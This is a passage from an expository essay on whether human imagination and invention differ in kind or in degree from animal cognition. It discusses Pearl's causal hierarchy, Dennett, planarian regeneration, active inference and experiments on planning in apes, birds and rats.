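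A patient who did not take the pill and recovered has X = 0 and Y = 1. In both models, U must then be 1. In model A she would also have recovered with the pill, but in model B she would have stayed ill. The models predict the same results for every observation and every experiment on X and Y, but they imply opposite counterfactual outcomes for this patient. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with an almost identical pair of models and a treated patient who died.

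The example works only because U is hidden and the researcher cannot run the same case twice. If the trait is permanent and the illness comes back, she can give this patient the pill next time and see what happens. The difficulty is therefore serious when the patient has died, but less so when an animal can try the same lever again tomorrow.

Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, had already described a hierarchy in which each level requires more detailed information than the one below. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the pill example is typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels remain distinct in almost every structural causal model. "Almost every" means that if a model were drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution, the chance that two of its levels merged would be zero. Answering questions at one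 level therefore requires knowledge from that level or a higher one, and more lower-level data, memory or computing time will not make up for a lack of it.

To show that imagining is a separate level from doing, the proof starts with any typical model and builds a second model by taking two settings of the background variables that lead to different outcomes and swapping those outcomes with a small probability. If the swap is done in the right way, every experiment gives the same results in both models, but some counterfactual questions have different answers.

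### When the levels meet

The theorem allows exceptions. If X is a coin toss and Y always equals X, experiments settle every counterfactual, because there is no hidden variation on which models could differ. Such cases have zero probability if mechanisms are drawn at random, but the mechanisms of daily life are not random draws. Doors, levers and falling cups behave nearly the same way every time.

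A nearly certain answer about what would have happened is often good enough. Suppose that food drops on 99 of every 100 occasions when an animal presses a lever and on 1 of every 100 when it does not, and that the presses come at random. Food would have dropped either way on at most 1 occasion in 100, so at most 1 of every 99 successful presses was unnecessary. Experience of pressing and not pressing therefore almost settles what would have happened without a given press. The same calculation does not settle the question for the pill, because all the patients who took it and recovered might have recovered anyway.

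Assumptions can also supply information missing from the data. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite their theorem. Researchers who know which variables affect which can often predict the effect of an intervention from observations alone. In the pill example, someone willing to assume that the pill never prevents a recovery could rule out model B, but would also have to conclude that the pill never helps, because equal numbers recover with and without it.

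The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who reviewed the book for the Boston Review in 2019, thinks Pearl should not separate causal from counterfactual thinking. He imagines somebody holding a fragile lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around her head. She foresees that the lamp will shatter if she lets go to swat the fly, so she keeps hold of it. She is then committed to the claim that the lamp would have shattered if she had let go. Maudlin concludes that nobody can reach the level of doing without also reaching the level of imagining.

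Pearl replied in *On Tim Maudlin’s Review of The Book of Why* (2019), a post on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He argued that one can predict the average effect of an intervention on a population without using counterfactuals. He added that some counterfactuals, such as whether a drug caused a particular man's death, cannot be expressed as questions about interventions.

The two men are thinking of different cases. A dropped lamp almost always shatters, so knowing what dropping it does is enough to know what would have happened if it had been dropped. The pill has no such regular effect. But even with the lamp, someone can be committed to a claim without thinking it. An animal might grip an egg carefully because it foresees the result of letting go, without considering a fall that did not happen.

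### What psychologists think is missing

The psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) also argue for a deep difference between human and animal minds, but in *The evolution of foresight* they attribute it to mental time travel, the ability to relive particular events from one's past and picture particular ones in one's future.

Some ways of preparing for the future are simpler than mental time travel. An animal may hoard food before its first winter by instinct, and another may learn that a certain sound means food is coming, but this learned behaviour depends on hearing the sound. General knowledge is more flexible, since somebody who knows that winters are cold can buy a coat in July. Mental time travel adds the details of a single occasion. Before a job interview, a person can imagine the likely questions and try out answers. She builds the scene by arranging remembered pieces in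 new ways, so there is no limit to the number of scenes she might imagine.

Suddendorf and Corballis argue that remembering and foreseeing depend on much the same abilities. Some patients with amnesia who cannot say what they did yesterday also cannot say what they might do tomorrow. Brain scans show overlapping activity when people remember and when they imagine the future. This shared basis could explain why memories of events are so often wrong. If people use such memories mainly as material for imagining the future, there would have been less selection pressure for the memories to be exact.

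Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis would credit an animal with mental time travel if it voluntarily solved a problem that it did not yet have and there was no simpler explanation, such as chance, instinct or learned habit. In 2007 they found no convincing case. They compare mental time travel to a theatre because it depends on several components working together rather than on a single faculty, and they suggest that other species may have some of these components. If so, there could be a threshold effect, with the ability appearing only when the last component is in place.

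In *The Gap* (2013), Suddendorf attributed the human difference to two traits. One is the ability to build nested scenarios, in which one imagined situation contains another. A woman planning a surprise party, for example, may imagine what her husband will suspect when his best friend claims to be busy on Saturday. The other is a strong drive to share such scenarios with other people, who can correct them or help carry them out. This second trait fits Walker's word "collectively", but it has no counterpart in Pearl's levels, because they concern the questions that a single reasoner can answer.

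In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that animals lack a different capacity. The title refers to Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. They accept that animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as one stick being longer than another. But they argue that animals can't reason about relations between relations, and so can't recognise that two things play the same role when they look nothing alike, as a valve in a water pipe and a switch in an electric circuit do. On this account, animals also have trouble with hidden causes such as germs or gravity, which people know only by the role they play. Bareinboim and colleagues cite an earlier review by Penn and Povinelli when they say that using causal information is arguably distinctive of humans.

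Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to describing invention. The Wright brothers designed their propellers by treating a propeller as a wing that moves in a circle. To do this, they needed to see that a wing and a propeller produce force in the same way, despite their different shapes and motions. They could not have learned that by picturing a particular day in the future or by asking how an earlier flight would have gone with a different pilot.

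A person can also lose one of the proposed capacities and keep another. Suddendorf and Corballis mention a patient, K.C., who could not recall a single event from his life but still knew how to play chess. A chess player has to consider moves that nobody has made yet, so K.C. apparently could still think about some things that had not happened, even though he had lost the kind of memory on which mental time travel depends. If several separate abilities let people think about what does not exist, an animal could share some of them, and there might be no single answer to whether it has "the" human capacity.

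### From kinds of question to kinds of mind

The causal hierarchy theorem is about what anyone can learn from given information, so it applies to people as well as to owls. A doctor who has read the results of the pill trial can't tell from them whether model A or model B is true, and neither could an owl. People answer such questions anyway by assuming something about how the pill works, and they are often wrong. Perhaps only humans make such assumptions, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

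Formal gaps between two kinds of question are common. However precisely a surveyor measures the floor of a house, she cannot work out its volume until she measures the height of the ceilings. Nobody would say that a surveyor who can give volumes has a different kind of mind from one who can give only floor areas, since the first may just have taken one more measurement.

Pearl and Mackenzie estimate that ten yes-or-no variables allow about 30 million causal questions, and that with more variables the questions soon outnumber the atoms in the universe. They argue that nobody could store a separate answer to each, so anyone who answers them reliably must have a compact model and a way of getting answers from it, which a mind limited to seeing lacks.

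This is a good argument that counterfactual reasoning requires a certain kind of representation, but it does not show that only humans have it. An animal might have a model of the two or three kinds of object it handles every day, while a person has models of thousands of things. They would then differ in range, which is a difference of degree.

The gap between doing and imagining also depends on what an animal uses to plan. An animal that only keeps track of how often each action works lacks the information to compute a counterfactual. One that uses something like the gardener's equation has that information and lacks only the habit of inferring U from what happened. The theorem does not show which of these is true of crows or chimpanzees.

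### Reconsidering the past and inventing a rocket

Another weakness of the argument as support for Walker's claim is that Pearl's counterfactuals are not the same as inventions. A structural causal model begins with a fixed list of variables, and an inventor has to add something to the list. The gardener can ask what would have happened with no feed or with ten scoops, but nothing in the equation Y = 2X + U would lead to the idea of a greenhouse. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise prove their theorem by comparing models with the same observable variables. A short computer program could answer every counterfactual question in the pill example correctly and still be unable to invent anything.

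An inventor does not always need to revise the past, either. Pearl and Mackenzie describe early humans planning a mammoth hunt by changing the number of hunters in a mental model from eight to nine and working out the new chance of success. The hunt has not happened yet, so by Pearl's definitions this is a question about doing. Asking what would happen if somebody built a certain rocket design is also a question about doing.

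Psychologists disagree about what counts as counterfactual reasoning, which helps to explain the confusion. According to Redshaw and Ganea's *Thinking about possibilities* (2022), some researchers include any thought about an alternative to reality. Others reserve the term for thoughts about a changed past, which children seem to manage only from about four to six years of age. The Lion Man is counterfactual in the broad sense. Its carver pictured a creature that did not exist, but did not need to ask what would have happened if the past had been different. The figure therefore does not show that its maker could answer the questions that Pearl puts at his highest level.

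Counterfactuals about the past can still help inventors, especially when something fails. In 1901 the Wright brothers' new glider produced much less lift than published figures had led them to expect. They wondered why, which Pearl would class as imagining, and came to suspect that the figures were wrong. They then built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small model wings, which is doing in Pearl's terms. They might not have known what to test without the suspicion, but they still needed the tests to design a better wing.

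## The case that the difference is one of degree

Charles Darwin doubted that there was an ability unique to humans, which Pearl, Deutsch and the psychologists all look for. In "Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals", part of *The Descent of Man* (1871), he called the difference between humans and the higher animals great but "one of degree and not of kind".

Darwin argued largely from intermediate cases. He thought the gap in mental power between a lamprey (a jawless fish) and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet other animals fill that wider gap with countless small steps. He also pointed out that nobody can name the age at which a child begins to form general ideas, because the ability grows too gradually. An ability that grows by tiny steps in one person could have grown in the same way over many generations.

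He applied this to imagination and to toolmaking. He described imagination as combining earlier images and ideas into something new, and he thought dogs, cats, horses and birds had a little of it because they seem to dream. But a sleeping dog that twitches its legs may only be reliving a chase, so dreams are weak evidence that animals combine old ideas into new ones.

Darwin's answer on toolmaking is better. The Duke of Argyll, a politician who wrote against him, had claimed that only humans shape a tool for a purpose. Darwin replied with the archaeologist John Lubbock's suggestion that early people who used flints as they found them would have splintered some by accident and used the sharp pieces. Breaking flints on purpose would then have been a small step, and shaping them roughly not a very large one. If so, the first person to break a flint deliberately was copying an accident and did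 not need to picture a tool that had never existed.

A series of small steps can still produce a difference in kind, as when water heated one degree at a time eventually boils. Darwin also imagined an ape admitting that the thought of shaping a stone into a tool was quite beyond it. He counted this as a difference of degree, but the ape he described lacks the ability rather than having less of it.

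### Dennett's four kinds of creature

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted Darwin's gradualism and tried to mark stages along the way. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, sorted living things by how they find out what works. Poisonous berries can illustrate each kind:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed habits. Those born with a taste for the berries die, and the others breed.
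- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things and repeat whatever brings a reward. One that survives a bad berry avoids the next.
- Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try an action on an inner model first. One that has watched a bird die after eating the berries can reject them without a taste.
- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use tools for thinking that others have made, above all words. A child avoids the berries because her grandmother warned her about them.

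In Popper's phrase, an inner model "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett adds that the model only needs enough information about the world's regularities that actions chosen with it usually turn out well. It need not be a miniature copy of the world.

One argument for continuity is that all four kinds produce variants and test them. Each kind is also a subset of the one before it, since a person who has words still learns by trial, and natural selection still acts on her. However, a creature without an inner model cannot reject an action before trying it, however many trials it survives, which is an argument for a break. Dennett drew both conclusions, rejecting sudden evolutionary leaps but also arguing that humans are "right off the scale" of intelligence that ranks pigs above lizards.

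The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck objected that it is not obvious how "turning the knobs" on existing traits could produce behaviour unlike anything in closely related species. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, agreed that it is not obvious, and conceded that he had said too little about how one kind of creature could evolve into the next. He then sketched a path from trial and error to inner models. Some animals may rank the actions open to them by the feeling each one arouses, as if some options smelled bad. A rat that falls ill once after eating an unfamiliar food will often avoid that food from then on. Dennett regards this aversion as a simple substitute for a model. It spares the rat further mistakes, but it depends so heavily on one association that an experimenter can easily trick the rat.

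The sketch makes it easier to believe that inner models evolved gradually, and Dennett thought that humans were probably not the only animals to have them. In his view, humans gain a larger advantage from using other people's tools. In Gregory's example, a pair of scissors makes its user more capable because somebody else has already worked out how to cut. Words help people think in the same way. Dennett therefore thought that comparing a human brain with a dolphin's was almost beside the point, because each human brain benefits from the work of millions of others. Walker allows for this with the word "collectively". If Dennett is right, the difference between an engineer and a chimpanzee may come more from what the engineer has received from other people than from the brain she was born with.

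### A worm with two heads

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who has written with Dennett, extends the continuum below animals with inner models, to cells and tissues. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he treats the normal shape of a body as a setpoint, like the temperature set on a thermostat. After an injury, cells grow, move or die until the body regains that shape, and then they stop.

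Levin often uses planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment in about two weeks. Each fragment replaces what it lacks and resizes the rest to match. Some species reproduce by splitting in two, so any mutation that does not kill a stem cell can spread through the lineage. As a result, cells in the same worm may carry different numbers of chromosomes. Even so, their regrown bodies are nearly always perfect.

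The setpoint can also change during an animal's life. Deer farmers have long known that a wound to an antler in one year can produce an extra branch at the same spot in later years, even though the deer has shed the wounded antler.

*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes a more controlled case, an experiment by Oviedo and colleagues on the planarian *Dugesia japonica*. Neighbouring planarian cells exchange electrically charged particles through channels called gap junctions, which lets them compare voltages. A piece from the middle of a worm normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. When the researchers briefly blocked the gap junctions with a drug, such pieces could grow a head at each end. Long after the drug had left the worms' tissues, the researchers cut the two-headed worms again in plain water, and the pieces still grew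 two heads.

A middle piece cut from a two-headed worm looks just like one from an ordinary worm, yet it grows two heads, so something in the tissue must store the difference. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* proposes that many tissues record past events in lasting changes to their electrical circuits, but biologists have not settled exactly what these records consist of.

Whatever the record is, it meets part of the definition of a representation, because it guides growth towards heads that are not there. But it is less clear what the record could be wrong about. A thermostat's 20 °C setting determines what the boiler will do, and it is not mistaken when the room is colder. One could call the two-headed setting an error because it differs from the shape that natural selection favoured, but the worm itself cannot discover that error.

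The tissue may also store much less than a shape. Beavers may build dams without having a dam in mind, although the results look planned. When the ethologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dennett took this as evidence that the behaviour consists of simple routines, each with only the information it needs. A planarian might similarly store only which ends of its body count as the front. If both ends did, the worm would grow two heads without any part of it having a plan of the whole.

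In *Looking for keys in model organisms* (2026), the philosopher Wiktor Rorot argues that researchers begin with "sketches" when they apply ideas from neuroscience to organisms with simple nervous systems or none. These sketches are incomplete matches between the ideas and the organisms, which guide research but may turn out to be wrong. For example, some botanists noticed that root cells seem to transport a growth hormone in small packets, much as nerve cells transport their chemical signals, and went on to describe "plant synapses". Levin's use of words such as "memory" for tissues may be useful in the same way, but that would not show that a worm's tissue imagines anything.

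### Has the lineage produced this shape before?

Even if the tissue does represent a two-headed worm, that state may have existed before. In the experiment by Oviedo and colleagues, the worms already had two heads when the researchers cut them again, so the tissue could have been restoring an earlier shape. But Levin's laboratory has also found treated worms that regrew with one head and then made two when cut again in water. Their tissue was apparently set to make a body those worms had never had.

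Two-headed planarians have existed before, though *Dugesia japonica* rarely grows two heads on its own. *Planarian regeneration in space*, a study by Levin's laboratory of worms that had travelled to the International Space Station, estimates that the laboratory kept about 15,000 untreated worms over five years without seeing a two-headed one. A natural rate above about 1 in 5,000 is therefore unlikely, but even a rate of one in a million would have produced a great many two-headed worms over the history of the species. Critics of the study pointed to old reports of two-headed worms in other planarian species. The researchers replied, in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration that cannot be explained*, that such reports do not give a rate for *Dugesia japonica*. This defends their statistics, but two-headed planarians count as never-actual only if none ever existed.

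*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that blocking the gap junctions in another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, can make genetically normal worms grow heads like those of other species. The worms grow heads that are new to them, but similar heads already existed in nature. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* treats even planarians with two and four heads as a model of how the bodies of very early animals took shape. If so, the experimental forms would be partly a return to old ones.

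The deer's extra branch is a better candidate for novelty, since no antler may ever have had a branch at exactly that point. But a snowflake's shape can be new in the same way. The wound also determined where the branch would grow. Nothing in the deer or the worm compared several possible shapes and chose one for what it would do.

### Scoring futures that never happen

Comparing possibilities is central to active inference, a theory of behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes an agent as having a model of the world and a set of possible courses of action, called policies. The agent predicts what it would observe under each policy, scores the predictions and follows the policy with the best score.

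The score combines risk and ambiguity, and lower is better for both. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the ones the agent prefers. Ambiguity measures how unsure the agent would be about what it will observe even if it knew the true state of the world. The theory represents preferences as probabilities, so a strong preference for food appears as a high probability of finding it.

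Suppose a hen can search for grain in short or long grass, and she prefers finding grain to going without by 90% to 10%. There is a 60% chance that the short grass has grain, and if it does, she will certainly see it. The long grass certainly has grain, but she has only a 70% chance of finding it. The risk of searching the short grass is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same calculation for the long grass gives 0.15.

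Searching the short grass has no ambiguity, because the result depends entirely on whether the grain is there. Searching the long grass is ambiguous because she may miss grain that is in front of her. Its ambiguity is −0.7 × ln(0.7) − 0.3 × ln(0.3), or about 0.61.

| Policy | Chance of finding grain | Risk | Ambiguity | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search the short grass | 60% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
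| Search the long grass | 70% | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The hen searches the short grass, even though she is more likely to eat in the long grass, because she will learn whether anybody has scattered grain there. If hunger raises her preference for finding grain to 99.99%, she chooses the long grass instead, because it then has the lower score (2.76, compared with 3.01 for the short grass).

Either way, the hen scores four outcomes and only one of them happens. If she searches the short grass and finds grain, she never experiences finding nothing there or either result in the long grass, although all three possibilities affected her decision. On this account, even a simple agent evaluates futures that never occur, and Walker's inventors do the same on a larger scale.

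The formula describes which patch the hen should choose, but a hen could choose well without calculating anything like it. Gut bacteria such as *E. coli* gradually reach places with more food by swimming in fairly straight runs and changing direction more often when the concentration of food falls. A scientist could describe a bacterium as preferring some futures to others, but it only needs to compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Active inference is therefore evidence of continuity only if simple agents carry out something like the scoring, and do not merely behave as if they did.

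### Prediction throughout life

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who wrote *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), thinks that this difference in mechanism matters less than what organisms achieve. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said that a brain's purpose is to predict several possible futures, each conditional on the animal's own actions, and pick the best one. He counts Friston's work as a modern version of this old idea. He also extends the idea to bacteria and mushrooms, which lack nerve cells but model their surroundings in ways that help them survive, and he sees little sense in denying that they are intelligent. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, extends talk of minds even to the weather.

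Agüera y Arcas defends this breadth by challenging anyone who thinks intelligence began with brains to say how it differs from an organism's general capacity to respond to its environment in ways that keep it going. The challenge is fair, but it concerns the lower end of the range. Even if bacteria and hens both predict, with no clear line between them, inventors might still do something that neither can.

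In Antikythera's *Many Worlds*, a chapter of his book, Agüera y Arcas compares planning to a fast form of evolution in imaginary worlds. Random variation supplies possible futures, and the mind stops exploring the poor ones early. For example, a traveller who sees that missing his flight would leave him stranded and broke need not work out that future in detail. This resembles Dennett's account of testing actions on an inner model, but Agüera y Arcas also argues that people can picture themselves in other circumstances only because they can model minds, including their own. He writes that more sophisticated minds can support simulated worlds and counterfactuals. So he thinks all living things predict, but only some of them imagine.

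### Choosing and composing

Someone who thinks the difference is one of kind can accept all of this and reply that choosing among familiar outcomes is different from composing a new one. The hen has two places to search and knows what finding grain is like. Her calculation can't add a third option, such as building a fence to keep the other hens out. Pearl's models have the same limit, since they start from a fixed list of variables.

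Dennett proposed a good test of composition, which is to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. A chimpanzee in a laboratory may know men, ropes, climbing and dustbins, but he wondered whether it could combine them in this way. People can do it as soon as they hear the words, and he suspected that they often prompt themselves with words too. If composition depends on language, and only humans have language, composition separates humans from every other animal.

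Some evidence suggests that language is not always necessary. Dennett discusses a monk known as Brother John, whose epileptic seizures could leave him without language, even in his own thoughts, for minutes or hours. During these attacks he could still assess what was happening around him and operate a tape recorder. Dennett was cautious about the case because Brother John had learned such skills with the help of words. The case suggests that people can do some practical tasks while they are without language, but not that someone who had never had language could do them.

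The continuity side can answer that composition also varies by degree. Joining two familiar things is less demanding than joining five. There are 4,950 ways to choose two things from a set of 100, and about 75 million ways to choose five. A mind that could hold a few more parts together could therefore form far more combinations without changing how it combined them.

Plans also vary in length. Dennett quotes the computer scientist John Holland on "stage-setting" moves, which are useful only because they make a later move possible. The masons' wooden frame is an example. An animal that can plan one such move has a little of the masons' ability. Dennett asks how far ahead a mind could plan like this without language to keep its thoughts in order.

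These comparisons all assume that the animal can combine familiar things into something new. If it can't, its difference from humans is not one of degree, the way it is between combining two parts and combining five. The case for continuity therefore needs at least one convincing example of another animal that can, and whether there is one is a question for experiments with animals.

### Could a threshold satisfy both sides?

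Darwin came close to a compromise. He wrote that if some mental powers were peculiar to humans, they were probably by-products of other advanced faculties, and mainly of the continued use of language, which would make them a threshold effect.

*AI Is Evolving*, by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, describes a simulation in which something new appears abruptly under unchanging rules. It starts with random strings of 64 bytes, in which eight of the 256 possible byte values act as instructions in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picks two strings, joins them, runs the result as a program, separates them and puts them back. Almost nothing happens for a few million rounds, and then strings appear that copy themselves. The paper compares this change to water freezing or boiling. The experiment is about the origin of life, not thought, but it shows that a system can acquire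 a new ability without anyone adding a new rule.

A simple calculation shows how invention might have crossed a threshold too. Suppose each new idea leads, on average, to R further ideas before people forget it. If R is less than 1, every chain of ideas eventually dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − R) ideas, counting the first. That is 2 ideas when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is greater than 1, some chains can continue forever. When R is 1.1, about 18% of new ideas start such a chain, assuming the number of further ideas varies randomly according to a Poisson distribution. Slightly better memory, teaching or language could raise R from 0.9 to 1.1, and inventions could then accumulate without limit.

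Both sides could accept much of this, because the ingredients differ only in degree, yet only a population above the threshold can build on its ideas indefinitely. But in this calculation that ability belongs to the population. Each person in it might have a mind only slightly better than those of her ancestors, so two populations could differ in kind even if their members did not. Walker's claim could still hold if individuals differed only in degree, since she allows that people may bring things about collectively. Deutsch's could not, because he thinks that each person can explain things and no other animal can.

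The compromise would also fail if composing requires a mechanism that other animals lack. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli think that other animals cannot recognise that two unlike things play the same role, and more memory alone would not supply that ability. Other animals would then have no new combinations to pass on, so their R would not be 0.9, just short of the threshold. If instead a threshold separates humans from other animals, some of those animals should occasionally combine familiar things in new ways, even if the results seldom lead any further. If they lack the mechanism, careful testing should show that apparent cases are instinct, habit or luck.

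## What other animals and young children can represent

Animals can't tell us whether they are imagining the future, so researchers set them problems that they could solve by representing something that has not happened, and then try to rule out easier ways of solving them. This also avoids some disputes about what counts as thinking. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, points out that some philosophers count very simple mental states as thoughts, while others reserve thinking for abilities such as reasoning or imagining the future. Philosophers who differ in this way could agree about everything an animal did and still disagree about whether it thinks.

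### Saving something for later

The least demanding experiments test whether an animal will prepare for an event like one it has already experienced. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, worked with bonobos and orangutans that had learned to push a plastic pipe into a container to release some grapes. Each ape then entered a room where a transparent panel blocked the container and the pipe lay among three useless objects. It could take objects with it when it left. An hour later the researchers let it back in, after removing the panel and any objects it had left behind. It could reach the grapes only if it had taken the pipe and brought it back.

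Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 attempts each and succeeded 7 times on average. One ape succeeded 15 times and another only twice. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that the orangutan Dokana still succeeded more than half the time when she had to wait overnight, and that the bonobo Kuno succeeded in 8 out of 12 attempts. In a further experiment, apes chose suitable tools when they could not see the apparatus.

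Daniel Povinelli, who wrote *Darwin's Mistake* with Penn and Holyoak, told Science News that the apes need not have thought about the future. They had used the pipe before but knew nothing about the other objects, so the pipe may simply have become attractive to them. Most of the apes also started bringing it back consistently only about halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were learning from each success.

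Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out the possibility that apes carried tools only because they associated them with food. They offered some apes food just for bringing back the right tool, with no apparatus to use it on. These apes hardly ever brought it back, though they should have if the association were enough. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, replies that the connection between tool and food was much less clear in this test, so it is hard to say what the apes should have done, whether they were planning or relying on association.

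In 2007 Raby and colleagues tested fewer than ten western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. Each bird spent some mornings in a compartment where it got breakfast and others in a second compartment where it got none. One evening the researchers unexpectedly provided nuts and places to hide them in both compartments, and the jays hid about three times as many in the one without breakfast. When the birds always got peanuts in one compartment and dog food in the other, they stored in each the food it usually lacked.

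The jays had no chance to learn that hiding nuts in these places was useful. But jays depend on hidden food, and natural selection may have given them a rule such as "store food where there is little of it", which would work without their imagining the next morning. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) mentions further experiments in which jays distinguished what they were hungry for now from what they would be hungry for later. Present appetite cannot explain that, though a specialised rule for managing stores still might.

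Kabadayi and Osvath therefore tested ravens on tasks for which hoarding would not have prepared them. Ravens seldom use tools, and nobody has seen wild ones barter. Five hand-raised birds took part, four in each task. They learned to release food from a box with a certain stone, or to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Later they had to choose from a tray that held the stone or the cap and three useless objects. The box or the person usually appeared only after a delay. In half of the experiments, the tray also held a less attractive piece of food, which a bird could have immediately if it gave up the stone or the cap.

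| Delay before the object was useful | Food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the cap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The ravens chose the right object the first time they faced each task, before they had experienced a delay. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that habit could not explain this. They also argued that the ravens considered how long they would have to wait for the reward, because the birds gave up the food on the tray more often when they could use the stone or the cap straight away.

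### What learned associations can do

Lind tried to reproduce the ape and raven results with a computer model that learns associations but cannot simulate the future. In the model, an animal gradually comes to value anything that regularly leads to something it already values. Clicker training uses the same principle, since a dog that hears a click before every treat soon works for the click itself.

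The cap shows how this could happen. In Lind's settings, the best food is worth 6, and each experience moves a learned value a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever comes next. When the raven first trades the cap, the sight of the person becomes worth 1.2. On the next trade, picking up the cap also starts to gain value, because it leads to the person. If we ignore a small cost of acting, after six trades picking up the cap is worth more than the food on the tray, which is worth 2. After the 35 trades that the ravens made in training, picking up the cap is worth about 5.98.

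A bird that had learned in this way would choose the cap on its first test, and would usually refuse the food on the tray, without thinking about the person who would come later. The model also did better on the raven experiment than on the ape experiment, just as the real ravens did better than the real apes. The ravens had more training than the apes, and had already learned that the other objects were useless.

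The simulation did not match the real ravens perfectly. Offering food on the tray deterred real ravens from choosing the cap more than it deterred simulated ones, and the simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did. Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out learned associations as a complete explanation. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a report on chimpanzees and orangutans that saved objects to trade later, similarly acknowledges that after so much training, the apes may have chosen the object only because it had so often brought them food.

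On either side's explanation, the apes and ravens were at most picturing a repeat of something they had already done many times, not inventing something new.

### Two outcomes that cannot both happen

In 2016 Redshaw and Suddendorf tested whether young children and great apes would prepare for two possible outcomes of the same event. They dropped an item into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so it could fall out of either exit. Ninety children and eight great apes (chimpanzees and orangutans) had the chance to catch it. None of the two-year-olds, the youngest children tested, covered both exits on the first attempt, but most of the four-year-olds did. No ape covered both consistently.

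Leahy and Carey argued in 2020 that anyone who covers only one exit has made a single guess. On their account, a two-year-old might simulate the item coming out on the left and treat that as what will happen. She may guess the right-hand exit next time, so she seems to be weighing two possibilities when she is considering only one at a time. Guessing also catches the item about half the time, which may give an ape little reason to try anything else.

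The apes may have failed for other reasons. Redshaw and Ganea note that animals tend to do better when food is already in one of two hiding places than when it has yet to fall one of two ways. Perhaps they understand both situations but have trouble planning what to do about the falling food. Their brains may instead keep track of two possibilities, even though the animals can't reason about how these are related. Or they may find hidden food by learned association and understand neither situation.

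The psychologist Jan Engelmann and his colleagues redesigned the test for a 2023 study. According to IstoÉ's *Chimpanzé e o princípio da incerteza* (2023), he thinks that putting a hand under each exit does not come naturally to chimpanzees, and that competition brings out more of their abilities. In the new version, food lay on two unstable platforms. A researcher dropped a rock down a tube onto one of them, which tipped its food towards the researcher unless the chimpanzee held it steady.

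Pieuvre.ca's *Prévoir deux scénarios, un talent pas seulement réservé aux humains* (2023) reports that 13 of the 15 chimpanzees steadied both platforms. More importantly, according to IstoÉ, the chimpanzees held both platforms less often when the rock went down one of two straight tubes, and they could see where it would land, than when it went down the forked tube. An ape that merely liked holding platforms would have held both equally often with both kinds of tube.

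Redshaw and Suddendorf replied that the chimpanzees may have mentally joined the outcomes with "and" instead of "or". An ape that expected rocks on both the left and the right would also hold both platforms, but it would not have understood that only one rock could fall. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) responded by citing an earlier experiment, in which chimpanzees stopped searching once they found a reward in the first box. If they had thought both boxes contained a reward, they should have kept searching.

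This answer is reasonable for hidden rewards but less convincing for falling rocks, because animals seem to handle uncertainty about where something already is more easily than uncertainty about what will happen.

*Chimpanzees weigh evidence before making decisions, just like humans* (2025) describes a study led by Hanna Schleihauf in which chimpanzees had to pick one of two boxes, only one of which held a slice of apple. Those that first heard something rattle in one box changed their minds when they then saw apple in the other, but those that saw the apple first stuck with it when they heard the rattle. The chimpanzees thus treated their first choice as open to correction, which fits badly with the idea that apes always take a single guess as fact. However, the apple was in one of the boxes, so they did not have to represent anything that had never existed.

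### Paths a rat never ran

Recordings from rats' brains give more direct evidence of what an animal represents. The hippocampus has cells that each fire mainly when the rat is at a particular spot. While the rat stands still, these cells can also fire in the order they would if it were running along a route. The experiments below used only a few rats each, as is usual when researchers implant electrodes.

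Gupta and colleagues (2010) recorded such sequences in rats that knew two routes around a maze. The rats' brains replayed routes that the rats had not run for more than ten minutes, and replayed a route more often when the rats had rarely run it. A few sequences joined familiar stretches of the maze in a new order, forming paths that the rats had never taken. These sequences go only a little beyond what the rats had done, because the paths existed in the maze and another rat could have run them.

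Redshaw and Ganea describe other recordings in which a rat's hippocampal activity represented both branches of a fork ahead of it. A rat's brain can therefore represent two possible futures at nearly the same time, although most two-year-olds do not prepare for both exits of a tube. Redshaw and Ganea caution that the rat may not be aware of either path or understand that taking one rules out the other.

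It is also uncertain whether such a sequence guides behaviour, as a representation must. Activity could spread from cell to cell through connections the rat had already learned, and happen to trace a new path that the rat never uses for anything.

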